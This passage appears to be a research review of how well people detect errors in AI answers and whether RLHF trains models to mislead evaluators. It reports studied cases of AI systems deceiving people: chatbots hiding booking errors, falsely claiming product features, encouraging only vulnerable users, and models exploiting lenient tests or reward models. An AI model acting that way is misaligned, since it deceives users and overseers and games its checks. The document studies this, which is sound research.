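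When software such as Lean checks a formal proof, people don't need to judge the proof themselves, however long or illegible it is. They still have to judge whether the formal statement expresses the intended problem and whether the proof relies on any extra assumptions. Errors in the statement can be easy to miss. For example, Lean's standard mathematical library defines division by zero as zero, so a formula that should exclude that case may mean something unexpected. But an evaluator can concentrate on the statement and the definitions it uses, which may be far shorter than the proof.

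A proof checker would accept the arithmetic in the wrong solution that makes Shawna's father 75, because 3 × 5 = 15 and 5 × 15 = 75 are both true. It would reject the solution only if someone had correctly translated the problem into formal language, with Shawna three times as old as Aliya. In physics and chemistry, the translation also includes assumptions about the world, such as that friction is small enough to ignore, and a formal proof cannot show that those assumptions are right.

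## Factual answers and summaries

An evaluator usually has to look up the facts to judge a factual answer, because a wrong date or name looks just like a right one. Longer answers take more work to check.

### Many claims in one answer

In *Merging Facts, Crafting Fallacies* (2024), an AI-written paragraph about a person's life contained about 21 separate facts. Annotators took three to five minutes to label them all, or 9 to 14 seconds per fact. When two annotators labelled the same paragraph, they agreed on 74% to 85% of the facts, depending on which model wrote it.

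Research reports take far longer to check. For *Why Your Deep Research Agent Fails?* (2026), two specialists checked the records of 20 AI research sessions, each with about 286 claims and 155 actions such as searches. One pass through all 20 took a specialist 25 to 50 hours, even with the web pages already at hand. *DeepFact* (Huang, Ribeiro and colleagues, 2026) reports that checking a single claim against the wider scientific literature can take hours.

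Suppose an evaluator has an 80% chance of catching each error, independently of the others. In an answer with k errors, the chance of missing at least one is

1 − 0.8^k

If an evaluator has a 20% chance of missing each error, independently of the others, the chance of missing at least one is 49% for an answer with three errors, 67% for five and 89% for ten. An evaluator who corrects the errors they find in a long answer will therefore often still pass on a mistake.

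If one error is enough to reject an answer, an evaluator falsely accepts the whole answer only by missing every error. With three errors, the chance of this is under 1%. Answers with a single error are the hardest to catch. An evaluator who has time to look up five of 21 facts, chosen at random, has a 76% chance of missing the error if only one fact is wrong, but a 42% chance of missing all the errors if three are wrong.

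Better models produce more of these hard cases. If a model gets 98% of its facts right and its errors are independent, about 35% of its 21-fact answers will contain at least one error, and four in five of those will contain exactly one.

### When an explanation supports the wrong verdict

*Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness* (Si, Goyal and colleagues, 2023) used claims that people had written to fool others, based on Wikipedia articles. Eighty crowdworkers each judged 20 claims, half of them true, with no time limit. ChatGPT read ten Wikipedia passages about each claim and wrote a short explanation of whether it was true. Its verdict was right 78% of the time.

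Si and colleagues assigned 16 people to each of five groups. The table shows how often people reached the same verdict as ChatGPT, including people in the three groups that never saw its verdict.

| Shown with the claim | Same verdict when ChatGPT was right | Same verdict when ChatGPT was wrong | d′ (calculated) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 61% | 51% | 0.3 |
| Ten Wikipedia passages | 79% | 46% | 0.9 |
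| ChatGPT's explanation | 87% | 65% | 0.7 |
| Explanations for and against | 73% | 44% | 0.8 |
| Passages and ChatGPT's explanation | 87% | 57% | 1.0 |

Si and colleagues found that when ChatGPT's explanation was wrong, people who read it judged 35% of the claims correctly, compared with 49% for people with no help and 54% for people given passages. Claims could only be true or false, so in the other 65% of cases, people who read the explanation accepted ChatGPT's wrong verdict.

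People with no help reached the same wrong verdict 51% of the time, so the explanation did not cause all of those mistakes. The samples are also small, as each person saw only four or five claims that ChatGPT had got wrong. The 95% interval for the 65% rate runs from about 53% to 77%, and the interval for the 14-point increase over no help runs from about −3 to 31 points. The 19-point gap between explanations and passages is slightly better established, with an interval from about 2 to 36 points.

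People checked claims faster with explanations (1.0 minute per claim) than with passages (2.5 minutes), and their overall accuracy was almost the same (74% and 73%). They spent about as long on claims with wrong explanations as on claims with right ones, so the wrong explanations don't seem to have made them suspicious. Many said that an explanation looked convincing, especially when it quoted the passages, or that they knew nothing about the topic and trusted ChatGPT.

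When people rejected a wrong explanation, the most common reason they gave was that it contradicted itself (41% of reasons). For example, ChatGPT was given the true claim that the American judge Charles Evans Hughes died in Massachusetts and was buried in New York. It called the claim false, then gave a place of death in Massachusetts and a cemetery in New York. A reader could catch this error without looking anything up, but a false fact in a consistent explanation leaves no contradiction to notice.

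### What two-sided explanations changed

Explanations for and against a claim reduced agreement with ChatGPT's wrong verdicts from 65% to 44%, but also reduced agreement with its right verdicts from 87% to 73%. People's ability to tell right verdicts from wrong ones, measured by d′, barely changed (0.7 without the explanations and 0.8 with them), so the explanations mainly made people less likely to follow ChatGPT in general. Palod and colleagues found a similar pattern with exam problems.

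Two-sided explanations can fail because a model can invent facts for the wrong side. One false claim was that the baseball manager Joe Torre ranked third in history with 2,326 wins. ChatGPT's supporting explanation repeated that he ranked third, while the opposing one correctly put him fifth. A reader could see that the two disagreed but not which was right. The most common reason people gave for their choice was that one side seemed stronger (42% of reasons). Another 27% of reasons were that both explanations supported the same verdict, which sometimes happened because ChatGPT had failed to argue for the side it was assigned.

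Two-sided explanations raised accuracy by 21 points when ChatGPT was wrong and lowered it by 14 points when ChatGPT was right. With effects of that size, they would improve overall accuracy only if ChatGPT was wrong more than 40% of the time. Passages would beat one-sided explanations only if ChatGPT was wrong more than about 30% of the time.

These thresholds favour one-sided explanations as models improve. If a model was wrong 5% of the time and people responded as they did in this experiment, they would judge 84% of claims correctly with its explanations and 78% with passages. But with the explanations, they would still accept 65% of the model's errors.

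### Sources and contradictions

Many AI systems now add links to their answers. Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025), in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, tested whether such links help. Each of 308 people answered eight yes-or-no or either-or questions. Each question appeared together with an answer from a fictional AI system called Theta, so agreement with a wrong answer counts as false acceptance. Half of Theta's answers were wrong. Theta's answers came with an explanation, three links, both or neither.

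| Shown with the answer | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 67.2% | 78.2% |
| Explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% |
| Sources | 73.4% | 68.2% |
| Explanation and sources | 79.9% | 76.9% |

People accepted wrong answers unusually often because Kim and colleagues chose questions that fewer than half of the people in a pilot study had answered correctly. One question was whether all mammals except the platypus give birth to live young. Many people don't know that echidnas also lay eggs, so the wrong answer fits what they already believe. This is also why people accepted more wrong answers than right ones when they saw no sources.

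Adding sources to a bare answer lowered acceptance of wrong answers by 10 percentage points and raised acceptance of right ones by 6, so people got better at telling them apart. Adding an explanation raised acceptance of both right and wrong answers. People accepted wrong answers with both sources and an explanation almost as often as wrong answers with neither, so the explanation cancelled most of the benefit of the sources.

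Most participants never opened a link. Participants accepted wrong answers 63% of the time when they opened a link and 76% of the time when they didn't. They chose when to click, so part of that difference may arise because people who were already doubtful were more likely to click. Kim and colleagues checked that the linked pages existed and were relevant, so the links were better than many that AI systems provide.

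A link can also make an answer look credible to people who don't open it. Some participants said they trusted an answer more just because it had sources, and confidence in the final answer rose from 4.9 to 5.4 on a seven-point scale when sources were added to a bare wrong answer. In *Plausibility as Failure*, a small and mostly qualitative study, Oliveira, Zagalo and colleagues (2025) similarly observed that evaluators relied more on fluent wording and plausible citations as tasks became denser.

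Here too, people accepted wrong answers less often when the explanation contradicted itself. They still accepted them 70% of the time, compared with 83% when the explanation was consistent. Three of the 12 explanations for wrong answers contradicted themselves. In one, Theta wrote that more than two thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, then gave populations of 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for the continent, which would make Brazil's share about half. The contradictions arose by chance on particular questions, so differences between the questions may explain some of the gap.

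### Assertive wording

An evaluator's impression of an answer also depends on its tone. In *Human Feedback Is Not Gold Standard*, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) had five models summarise news articles, describe products and answer how-to questions. In a hidden instruction, they asked the models to sound either authoritative and persuasive or cautious and uncertain. Crowdworkers then marked the errors in each answer, and the researchers carefully checked a subset for comparison.

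| Style of answer | Factual errors marked by crowdworkers | Factual errors marked by the researchers |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 4.3% of answers | 20.3% of answers |
| Assertive | 2.2% | 24.6% |
| Cautious | 7.1% | 12.5% |

Even if every answer the crowdworkers marked really had a factual error, they missed about 79% of the faulty answers in the ordinary style, 91% in the assertive style and at least 43% in the cautious style. These shares are rough because the researchers seem to have checked only about 50 to 60 answers in each style. For example, their figure of 24.6% matches 14 of 57 answers, which gives a 95% confidence interval of about 15% to 37%.

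The crowdworkers' rates are also based on group verdicts. Several people judged each answer, and Hosking and colleagues used the most common verdict, so an error that only one person noticed would usually be recorded as missed. An attentive evaluator could therefore have caught more errors than the table suggests.

Lack of time probably explains much of the shortfall. Crowdworkers were instructed to check facts on Wikipedia or Google, but they earned £0.60 for each pair of answers, and median pay was over £13 an hour. That implies they typically spent less than three minutes looking for seven kinds of error in two answers.

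Assertive wording had a similar effect on errors that people could check without a search. Crowdworkers also marked whether an answer misrepresented information in the request, such as the article it was meant to summarise. They found such errors in 5.0% of ordinary answers and 2.6% of assertive ones, while the researchers found them in 15.2% of ordinary answers and 19.3% of assertive ones.

People may mark more errors in cautious answers because the hesitant tone makes a poor impression, rather than because they read those answers more carefully. Hosking and colleagues also showed crowdworkers answers that belonged to a different request. People marked more factual errors in these answers, although they were no less factual than the others. A poor general impression can evidently make people report errors that aren't there. Assertive wording may therefore mainly make people readier to accept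 an answer, whether it is right or wrong. This matters for RLHF because people also rated assertive answers higher overall, and Hosking and colleagues found preliminary signs that RLHF makes answers more assertive.

### People compared with search-based checkers

Findeis, Weers and colleagues (2025), in *Can External Validation Tools Improve Annotation Quality for LLM-as-a-Judge?*, compared people with a program that splits a long answer into separate facts and searches the web for each one. They had GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model, write two answers to each of 100 factual questions, then planted one to three wrong names, numbers or dates in one of the two without changing its style.

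Three non-expert annotators compared every pair. They called 18% of the pairs a tie and picked the more accurate answer in 76.8% of the rest. Counting ties, they chose the right answer in about 63% of pairs and the faulty one in about 19%. The search-based system chose correctly about 80% of the time.

The 76.8% figure for people excludes the pairs in which they saw no difference. Those pairs were probably the hardest, so the system's real advantage may be larger than it looks. But searching added little to the best AI judge's accuracy. GPT-4o was right 78% of the time with detailed instructions and no search, compared with 63% when the instructions only asked it to pick the better text.

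Comparing two answers can also make errors easier to spot. In one pair of texts about the Leaning Tower of Pisa, the tower had eight storeys in one and nine in the other. A person who notices the conflict knows to look up the number of storeys, but a single answer would give them no particular reason to check it.

Search-based checkers and people often agree on individual facts. In *How Does Response Length Affect Long-Form Factuality* (2025), three annotators with full internet access judged 786 facts from AI-written biographies, and an automatic checker agreed with the majority on 89.3% of them. The study treated the majority's judgment as correct, so its results can't show whether the checker or the annotators were right about the other 10.7%.

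### Experts checking research reports

Huang and colleagues gave experts much harder claims, taken from long AI-written reports on research questions the experts had proposed. Every expert had published as first author in the relevant field and chose the three reports they felt most confident about. The researchers hid test claims among the others and told the experts that their full pay depended on passing such tests.

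The experts judged only 60.8% of the test claims correctly. Four fifths of these claims had planted errors, such as a misattributed source or a finding stretched beyond the evidence, so someone who rejected every claim would have scored 80%. Huang and colleagues don't report the false acceptance rate, but it can be bounded. If the experts got every sound claim right, they accepted 49% of the faulty ones. If they got every sound claim wrong, they accepted 24%. (This assumes that any rejection of a faulty claim counted as correct.)

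Accuracy rose to 90.9% when experts reviewed disputes instead of checking claims from scratch. An AI system judged the claims and gave evidence wherever it disagreed with the current verdict. The expert then compared the two arguments and could change the verdict. Four rounds with increasingly capable systems removed most of the initial errors.

The AI system drew experts' attention to the claims in doubt and gave them a specific reason to reconsider, instead of showing them an explanation in favour of an answer. The experts also knew the field well enough to judge that reason. But they had several chances to correct each verdict, so the improvement doesn't show how well they would do after reading the evidence once.

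### Errors in summaries

Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022) found in *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators* that people missed most of the errors deliberately hidden in summaries. They missed them even though a summary is in one respect easier to check than a general factual answer, because the evaluator knows which text to consult. One group of contractors wrote summaries of some aspect of a text, each with a flaw meant to be hard to detect. Other contractors then listed as many faults in each summary as they could. They had no time limit and instructions to take long enough to cover all possible criticisms at least 90% of the time.

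Participants found the hidden flaw in 27% of the misleading summaries (95% interval about 17% to 37%). When they also saw eight criticisms written by an AI model, they found it in 45% (about 35% to 55%). As with planted bugs in programs, missing the flaw is not quite the same as accepting the summary.

With AI help, the average number of valid criticisms per summary rose from 0.62 to 0.96, and the share of criticisms that were valid barely changed. The people who wrote the misleading summaries considered 73% of the unaided criticisms valid and 71% of the aided ones. As with the disputes in DeepFact, people benefited when an AI model pointed out a possible error.

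Natural errors can be just as hard to notice. For *STORYSUMM*, Subbiah, Ladhak and colleagues (2024) collected 96 AI summaries of short stories posted on Reddit. The stories averaged 767 words, short enough to read in a few minutes. Four workers from Amazon Mechanical Turk judged whether each summary was faithful to its story, and it counted as faithful if at least three said it was. By this rule, the workers approved 97% of the summaries. Freelancers from Upwork approved 64%. The researchers approved 45% according to the paper, although its later figures imply about 55%.

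These approval rates let us calculate the minimum share of unfaithful summaries that workers accepted. The Mechanical Turk workers rejected only about three summaries, while the researchers considered at least 43 unfaithful, so the workers must have accepted at least 93% of those. For the Upwork workers, the same calculation gives a minimum of only about 19%.

Subbiah and colleagues' own verdicts were imperfect. The three researchers initially agreed on only 46% of the summaries and had to discuss the rest. They also had three Upwork workers check the summaries sentence by sentence. At least two of these workers found the same error in 35 summaries, and the researchers had missed the error in 11 of them. In one, the narrator traded a gold coin for 15 silver ones instead of three. A reader following the plot can easily miss such an error, even though it is obvious once pointed out.

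AI suggestions had mixed results here. GPT-4 listed possible errors in each summary, and three new workers decided whether they agreed. The workers flagged 29 of the 35 summaries with known errors, while the researchers flagged 24. But the workers also flagged 36 of the 61 summaries that the sentence-by-sentence check had passed, while the researchers flagged 19. Some of these extra flags pointed to real errors, but in at least one case the workers accepted GPT-4's false claim that a correct detail was wrong.

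Subbiah and colleagues suggest that errors are getting harder to detect as models improve. One of the three workers had missed the error in 40% of unfaithful summaries by older models (6 of 15) and 75% of those by newer models (15 of 20). However, the newer models summarised different stories, which were about 40% longer on average, and this may explain part of the increase.

### Summaries of whole books

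An evaluator would need days of paid work to read a whole book before checking a summary of it. For *FABLES*, Kim, Chang and colleagues (2024) avoided this by hiring people who had already read one of 26 recent novels or other narrative books. The researchers split each AI summary into about 20 to 27 claims, and a reader judged every claim with the book at hand. Checking five summaries of the same book took about 11 hours, or more than five minutes per claim, and cost $200.

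The study has no false acceptance rate because it treated the readers' verdicts as correct. It does show why a hurried evaluator would struggle to spot unfaithful claims. For half of them, no single passage contradicted the claim, and readers had to combine evidence from different parts of the book. For example, in one summary, a character was under pressure from his father to join the family business. To reject this, a reader had to know that the father was bribing people to get the son his dream job.

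Searching the text for the claim's words would expose an invented quotation, but it wouldn't settle a case like this. The best summaries also had so few errors that a spot check could miss them. Claude 3 Opus, the most faithful model in the study, averaged about one unfaithful claim for every two summaries, plus one or two claims per summary that the book only partly supported.

### Choosing what an evaluator sees

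Companies increasingly use AI to pull specific details from documents into a table, which a person then checks. Irons, Cooper and colleagues (2026) tested three ways of helping people with that check. They took three popular science articles about endangered animals and had an AI model extract five details from each, such as the location of a study and its main finding. They then replaced 30% of the answers with plausible wrong ones.

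One group of 54 people could consult the full article. Another saw the three paragraphs that best matched the answer's wording, and a third saw an AI explanation. Overall accuracy hardly differed, at 86%, 83% and 81%, but the groups made different mistakes. If w is the share of answers that are wrong, the false acceptance rate is

f = (approval rate − accuracy + w) / 2w

With w at 30%, the reported averages give the following rates.

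| Checking aid | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | d′ | Time per correct judgement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full article | 91% | 26% | 2.0 | 46 seconds |
| Three paragraphs | 84% | 19% | 1.9 | 33 seconds |
| AI explanation | 98% | 60% | 1.8 | 25 seconds |

People with an AI explanation accepted more than twice as many wrong answers as people with the article. Both groups were about equally good at telling right answers from wrong ones (their d′ values are close), which suggests that the explanation mainly made people more willing to accept answers. They also accepted almost every right answer, which kept their overall accuracy reasonable. In the finished table, about 21% of the answers accepted with the explanation would be wrong, compared with 11% for the full article and 9% for the paragraphs.

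The way Irons and colleagues presented the explanation probably contributed to this. They told participants that a different AI would check the answer and explain whether it was correct, but they had asked that AI to justify the answer. It sometimes objected to a wrong answer anyway, so the 60% average includes cases where the explanation warned people of the error. People probably accepted wrong answers more often than that when the explanation defended the answer.

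Short extracts had the opposite effect. Irons and colleagues suggest that people rejected an answer when the paragraphs didn't contain enough to confirm it. This kept wrong answers out of the table but also excluded some right ones.

The choice of aid mattered most for longer answers. When the answer was a location or a piece of technology, accuracy was about the same in all three groups. For lists and summaries, such as the threats to an animal or the main finding, people with the full article were significantly more accurate than people with an AI explanation, who accepted far more answers than either other group. Irons and colleagues made this comparison after seeing the overall results, so it needs confirmation.

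The planted errors may also have been easier to catch than natural ones. One article listed predators, changes in spring weather and the loss of eggs and chicks as threats to a Scottish bird. The wrong answer listed logging, road traffic and feral pigs, so a person could reject it after checking any one item. If only one item had been wrong, they might have had to check all three.

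## Does training on human approval raise false acceptance?

After Wen and colleagues trained a model with RLHF, evaluators accepted its wrong answers much more often, both on reading questions and on programming tasks. One explanation is that a model trained to win approval also learns to win approval for wrong answers. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll doubt that the experiment supports this explanation, because the training had unusual features that they consider bugs.

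### From biased ratings to convincing errors

The argument that RLHF raises false acceptance has four premises: human ratings contain systematic mistakes, reward models learn these mistakes, training steers the language model towards answers that exploit them, and those answers also fool people whose ratings weren't used in training.

Training on human approval can raise false acceptance only if evaluators' mistakes are systematic. Suppose evaluators accept 40% of wrong answers, whatever those answers look like. A model then gains nothing by being wrong in one way instead of another. But if they accept 30% of wrong answers written in a plain tone and 60% of those written in a confident tone, the model can gain approval just by changing its tone.

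The approval rate shows how much a model gains from each route. If w is the share of answers that are wrong, and evaluators accept right answers at the rate h and wrong ones at the rate f, then

approval rate = (1 − w)h + wf

Training on human approval gives a model the most incentive to produce convincing errors when the model is often wrong and evaluators are poor at noticing. Suppose half the answers are wrong, and evaluators accept 80% of right answers and 40% of wrong ones, for an overall approval rate of 60%. Cutting the share of wrong answers from 50% to 40% raises approval to 64%, while raising the false acceptance rate from 40% to 50% raises it to 65%. If only 5% of answers are wrong, the same rise in false acceptance adds just half a point. Whether training actually makes errors more convincing also depends on whether that is easier to learn than answering correctly.

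There is good evidence that people's mistakes are systematic. Hosking and colleagues found that crowdworkers missed more errors in assertive answers. They also had a separate group rate the overall quality of answers, and estimated how much each kind of error lowered the rating. Refusing to answer lowered it most, while factual errors and misrepresentations of the request lowered it much less. A reward model trained on such ratings would therefore learn only a weak penalty for false statements.

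The evidence that training exploits these preferences is weaker. Assertiveness and rated quality were strongly correlated in the same study (0.68, where 1 is a perfect correlation). Llama 2 13B, trained with RLHF on a lot of preference data, sounded more assertive than models whose answers people rated equally good. Hosking and colleagues call this evidence preliminary. The models also differed in size and training data, so RLHF may not explain the difference.

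The last premise is the hardest to establish, because the language model learns from the reward model's scores and can pick up tricks that work only on the reward model. Wen and colleagues give the example of a summarising model that scored well on an automatic measure of quality with barely readable summaries. Any reader would have rejected them. Researchers therefore have to show answers to people to find out whether training produces answers that fool them.

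### How Wen and colleagues trained their models

For the reading task, Wen and colleagues started with Llama-2-7B, a small open model from Meta. They first trained it to imitate 531 answers and arguments from the debate study by Michael and colleagues, to teach it the format. Then they trained it against a reward model using PPO, a common algorithm for RLHF.

They ran this training twice, with different reward models. One learned from people's verdicts on about 8,500 answers to *QuALITY* questions, each with an argument written by a person or GPT-4. These verdicts came from the study by Khan and colleagues, in which evaluators had no time limit. The other reward model learned from about 38,700 Arena votes.

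For programs, Wen and colleagues could not find enough human verdicts to train a reward model, so they used a simple rule to imitate evaluators. Evaluators in the pilot study had relied on a few easy tests, so a program earned a reward of 1 if it passed the two simplest tests for its problem, and 0 otherwise. The simplest tests were those that the most programs from the untrained model passed. The model was DeepSeek-Coder-7B, which had first learned to imitate about 2,100 reference solutions.

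The evaluators' verdicts correlated more strongly with the rule, which was whether a program passed two easy tests (0.59), than with whether the program was correct (0.49). The correlation between two evaluators was 0.63, so the rule matched an evaluator's verdicts almost as well as another evaluator did.

### Training on correctness instead

Any long training might make a model more fluent, so a rise in false acceptance after training doesn't show that flawed rewards caused it. Wen and colleagues therefore trained models with a reward that had no such flaw, given to a reading answer only if it was correct and to a program only if it passed every test.

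Evaluators then judged answers to 160 of the 250 questions. The models had become more accurate, but approval rose only slightly or fell. False acceptance rose much less than with the flawed rewards. Evaluators of programs also became better calibrated, meaning their confidence matched their accuracy more closely.

This control is the best evidence that the reward caused the difference, because the training method was otherwise the same. But if about half of the 160 answers were wrong, each false acceptance rate is based on roughly 80 judgements, so chance could move it by about 11 points in either direction. In the reading task, the rate is also lower partly because the many "unsure" responses to unconvincing explanations counted as rejections.

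### The failed replication

Chandna, Fluri and Carroll had planned to build on the experiment and started by running its published code. They posted their critique, *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, in December 2025 and presented it at the machine-learning conference ICLR in 2026.

The replication at first produced the same result as the original study, with the reward model's scores rising during training while accuracy fell slightly. But the trained models each gave the same letter, either A or B, in about 98% of their answers. The starting model that Wen and colleagues had released already chose B 88.5% of the time. If the correct answers are evenly split between A and B, a model that always picks the same letter is right about half the time, whatever the questions are.

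A possible reason is in the code, which cut each story to 482 tokens during training, about a tenth of the average length. Chandna and colleagues used GPT-4o to compare the full and shortened stories, and it classified 86–88% of the shortened ones as lacking enough information to answer the question. A model that answered all the remaining questions correctly and guessed on the others would be right about 56% of the time. The untrained model was already right about 52% of the time, so teaching it to read better could have made it only slightly more accurate.

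The reward models received the question, the two options and the model's answer with its argument, but none of the story. Without the story, a reward model can't distinguish real quotations from invented ones or check which option is right. It can only reward arguments that resemble the ones people approved. The reward model trained on Arena votes had a further problem because it was trained to judge ordinary chat answers, not answers about a text it wasn't given.

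Chandna and colleagues then repeated the training with the Arena reward data, but gave the full story to both the language model and the reward model. To handle the longer texts, they switched to Llama-3.1-8B. They also changed the instructions, for instance by having the model reason before answering. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, whereas in the original experiment it had gone from about 52% to 50%. The reward model's scores also rose, so higher scores now went with better answers.

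To see which change mattered, Chandna and colleagues kept the new model and instructions but shortened the stories again and hid them from the reward model. Accuracy stayed close to chance, which shows that the model needed the full story to improve. But accuracy no longer fell as the scores rose. The exploitation of the reward model had disappeared even with the text missing, which contradicts their claim that the missing text was entirely responsible for it. The new model or the new instructions must have contributed. For example, they had instructed the reward model to distrust quotations that did not match the story, and this alone could have reduced the reward for invented evidence.

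The researchers did not separate these two changes because they had little computing time and each run took about three days on eight large processors. Their test for exploitation was also narrow. They looked for rising scores with falling accuracy, but a model whose scores rise while its accuracy stays flat could also be getting better at persuasion.

### The original authors' reply

Chandna and colleagues report that the original authors described the reward models' flaws as an intrinsic part of the design, not as bugs. In their view, a reward model without access to the story simulates a person who has too little time to check a long text. They pointed out that evaluators in earlier studies, such as the one by Khan and colleagues, had not seen the story either. They also said that popular training software commonly cuts texts short, and that many companies cannot afford to train on long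 texts, even if the leading laboratories can.

The researchers also defended the word "unintended". They had not told the model to deceive anyone, trained it on deceptive examples or rewarded deception. They had built flaws into the reward, but the people who later judged the answers had different weaknesses from the reward models, so the researchers considered the effect on people a real finding. They accepted that intention is a matter of degree and that others might draw the line elsewhere.

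The comparison with earlier studies is only partly convincing. Evaluators in those studies had verified quotations and could question the adviser or hear an opponent. The reward models had none of these safeguards, and they also had less information than the evaluators they were meant to represent, who had the full story.

Wen and colleagues wrote that they had used a standard RLHF procedure, and contrasted their work with experiments that provoke bad behaviour on purpose. But in their reply, they called the trained model a "model organism", meaning a model that researchers deliberately give a flaw to study it. Results from a model organism can show that something is possible, but not how often it happens in ordinary training.

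The paper's main text doesn't discuss the missing stories, but a table in its appendix lists the reward model's input as the question, the options and the answer with its argument. Chandna and colleagues are therefore not quite right when they write that the paper never mentions the omission. However, the same table also leaves the story out of the language model's input, although that model did receive a shortened version, so even a careful reader could have taken the omission for shorthand.

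The dispute is part of a wider one about standards of evidence. Gupta, Nutter and colleagues (2026), including Fluri, argue in *Position* that many studies of misaligned AI need stronger evidence to support critical safety decisions.

### What the rerun does not settle

The critique doesn't change the measured rates, since people did judge the answers and accepted more of the wrong ones after the model was trained. In one respect, the flaws make this result more striking, because the model was trained with a reward model that had no access to the story, yet its arguments also persuaded people who did. That supports the premise that tricks learned from a reward model can carry over to people.

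No human evaluators judged the corrected model's answers, so its false acceptance rate is unknown. A more accurate model can still make errors that are harder to catch. In the corrected run, the share of wrong answers fell from 51% to 28%. If false acceptance had risen from 41% to 65%, as it did in the original experiment with the *QuALITY* reward model, evaluators would have caught a smaller share of the errors, but accepted errors would still have fallen from about 21% to 18% of all answers.

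The critique casts serious doubt on the link to ordinary RLHF. A developer who wants a model to answer questions about documents would normally show it the documents and try to give the reward model enough information to tell good answers from bad ones. In the one available rerun under those conditions, training made the model more accurate. The original reading experiment is therefore good evidence about what happens when the model mostly cannot find the right answer and the reward model cannot check it, but it provides little evidence about how much false acceptance rises when both have the information they need.

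Chandna and colleagues agree that training on human feedback creates an incentive to mislead people, and that this has already happened in commercial systems that learned from users' ratings. But they question how large the effect is when the ratings come from paid annotators, who receive instructions and usually have no stake in the answer.

### Why the programming result is less affected

The critique of the programming half is milder. The training code cut short the descriptions of about a third of the problems and limited programs to 384 tokens. Chandna and colleagues suggest that the limit could have encouraged dense code, which people find harder to read, and that the model may have written more complicated programs to cover cases missing from the shortened descriptions. They did not rerun this training, and they said they would be somewhat surprised if these flaws explained most of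 the effect.

The control is also evidence against that explanation. The model rewarded for passing every test probably worked under the same length limits, so those limits should have made its programs harder to judge too. But false acceptance rose much less for that model, and evaluators' confidence became more accurate. The reward for passing two easy tests therefore remains the most plausible cause.

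That reward involved no human ratings, however, so the experiment did not include the step in which a reward model learns people's mistakes. The researchers wrote the mistake into the rule themselves. The result is therefore weaker evidence about RLHF, but more relevant to how developers now train models to program, where tests that are too easy give the model the same incentive.

### When correctness is the only reward

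Answers can become harder to judge even when human approval is not part of the reward. When Kirchner and colleagues rewarded a model only for correct answers to school mathematics problems, contractors ended up making nearly twice as many errors in judging its solutions. This seems to conflict with the control experiment by Wen and colleagues, in which training on correctness had little effect on false acceptance.

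Much of the difference may come from how the two studies collected verdicts. Contractors in the mathematics study had to guess when they could not follow a solution, while evaluators in the reading task could choose "unsure". Having to guess about the same unconvincing explanations would have produced a higher false acceptance rate.

The two rewards probably also change the text in different ways. Rewarding approval favours whatever persuades people, such as a coherent argument for a wrong option. If only the final answer is rewarded, the explanation can become disorganised or unreadable. Both can raise the number of mistakes. Better-informed raters would help against persuasive wrong answers, but to prevent unreadable explanations, developers would have to reward legibility as well as correctness.

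### Evaluators who see only part of the situation

A theoretical result helps explain when approval and correctness come apart. For right and wrong answers, the gap between them follows from the formula for the approval rate:

approval rate − share of right answers = wf − (1 − w)(1 − h)

The term wf is the share of all answers that are wrong and accepted, and (1 − w)(1 − h) is the share that are right and rejected. If training raises approval without making more answers right, the gap between approval and accuracy grows. Evaluators must then be accepting a larger share of the wrong answers, a larger share of the right ones, or both.

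Lang and colleagues (2024), cited in *RLHS* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025), studied a more general version of this problem, in which an evaluator sees only part of what an AI system did, such as the view from one camera. The evaluator imagines which situations could have produced that view and rates the system by how good those situations are on average. Training on these ratings favours a system that makes good situations seem likely, whether or not they occurred.

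Lang and colleagues compared the system an evaluator rates highest with the system that is actually best. They proved that, unless the two are the same, the evaluator must overestimate the first system more than the second, underestimate it less, or both. Overestimation is the worrying outcome, and when answers are either right or wrong, it means accepting wrong ones. Less underestimation can be harmless, but it can also waste effort. For example, a child told to vacuum the house might clean only the rooms where their parents are, so that the parents notice the work.

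The proof assumes unlimited ratings and training that finds the best possible system, and it doesn't predict the size of either effect. In the proof, the condition that matters is that the evaluator lacks information the rating depends on, and the reward models in the reading experiment were an extreme case of this.

### Training on immediate feedback from users

Users who rate a conversation as soon as it ends are often in a similar position. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) studied this with simulated users in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*. In one task, a chatbot tried to book a flight or similar service, but the booking tool returned an error that the user could not see. Users tended to give negative feedback when the chatbot mentioned the error. After training on this feedback, the chatbot often claimed the booking had succeeded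 or tried to talk the user out of making it.

In another task, users asked for support with harmful wishes, such as taking drugs, and only some of them rewarded the chatbot for encouraging them. Even when just 2% did, the model learned to recognise them from hints in the conversation and behaved normally with everyone else. A check on average users would probably miss this. Carroll, one of the two lead authors, also worked on the critique of Wen and colleagues.

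Liang and colleagues tested a chatbot in a simulated shop. The chatbot was given the features of three products, and the customer, played by another AI model, had to ask about them. Customers rated the chatbot before they learned whether a product met their needs. As training continued, their satisfaction rose, but the real value of their purchases fell until it was negative on average. In one example, a customer wanted a television with 8K resolution. The trained chatbot said that two of the three televisions had it, when neither did.

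*Machine Bullshit* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025), a later study of the same trained models, measured how often the chatbot made such false claims, varying what it knew about the feature the customer wanted.

| What the chatbot knew | Claimed that the product had the feature, before RLHF | After RLHF |
|---|---|---|
| The product had it | 87.5% | 97.8% |
| Nothing about the feature | 20.9% | 84.5% |
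| The product did not have it | 11.8% | 67.9% |

The last row matters for the dispute about the reading experiment because the chatbot in the shop had the information it needed to be right and still learned to make false claims. The language model in the reading experiment usually lacked that information, so inventing evidence may have been its only way to earn a reward. Liang and colleagues also asked the models multiple-choice questions to find out which claims the models treated as probably true. They concluded that the models' statements had come to depend less on what the models treated as probably true, and that the models had not become more confused about the facts.

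In both experiments, the rater could not check the answer. Liang and colleagues changed this in *RLHS* by showing the simulated customer the outcome of the purchase before asking for a rating. Satisfaction and real value then rose together. This fits the corrected reading experiment, in which the reward model was given the story and accuracy improved.

The percentages show how often a chatbot said something false, not how often a person would have believed it, because AI models gave the feedback during training and another AI model classified the claims in *Machine Bullshit*. In an online study by Liang and colleagues, real people made better choices and were more satisfied when they used chatbots trained on feedback given after the outcome. This suggests that the effect reaches people, but the study compared two ways of training and measured the quality of people's choices, not whether they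 thought an answer was correct.
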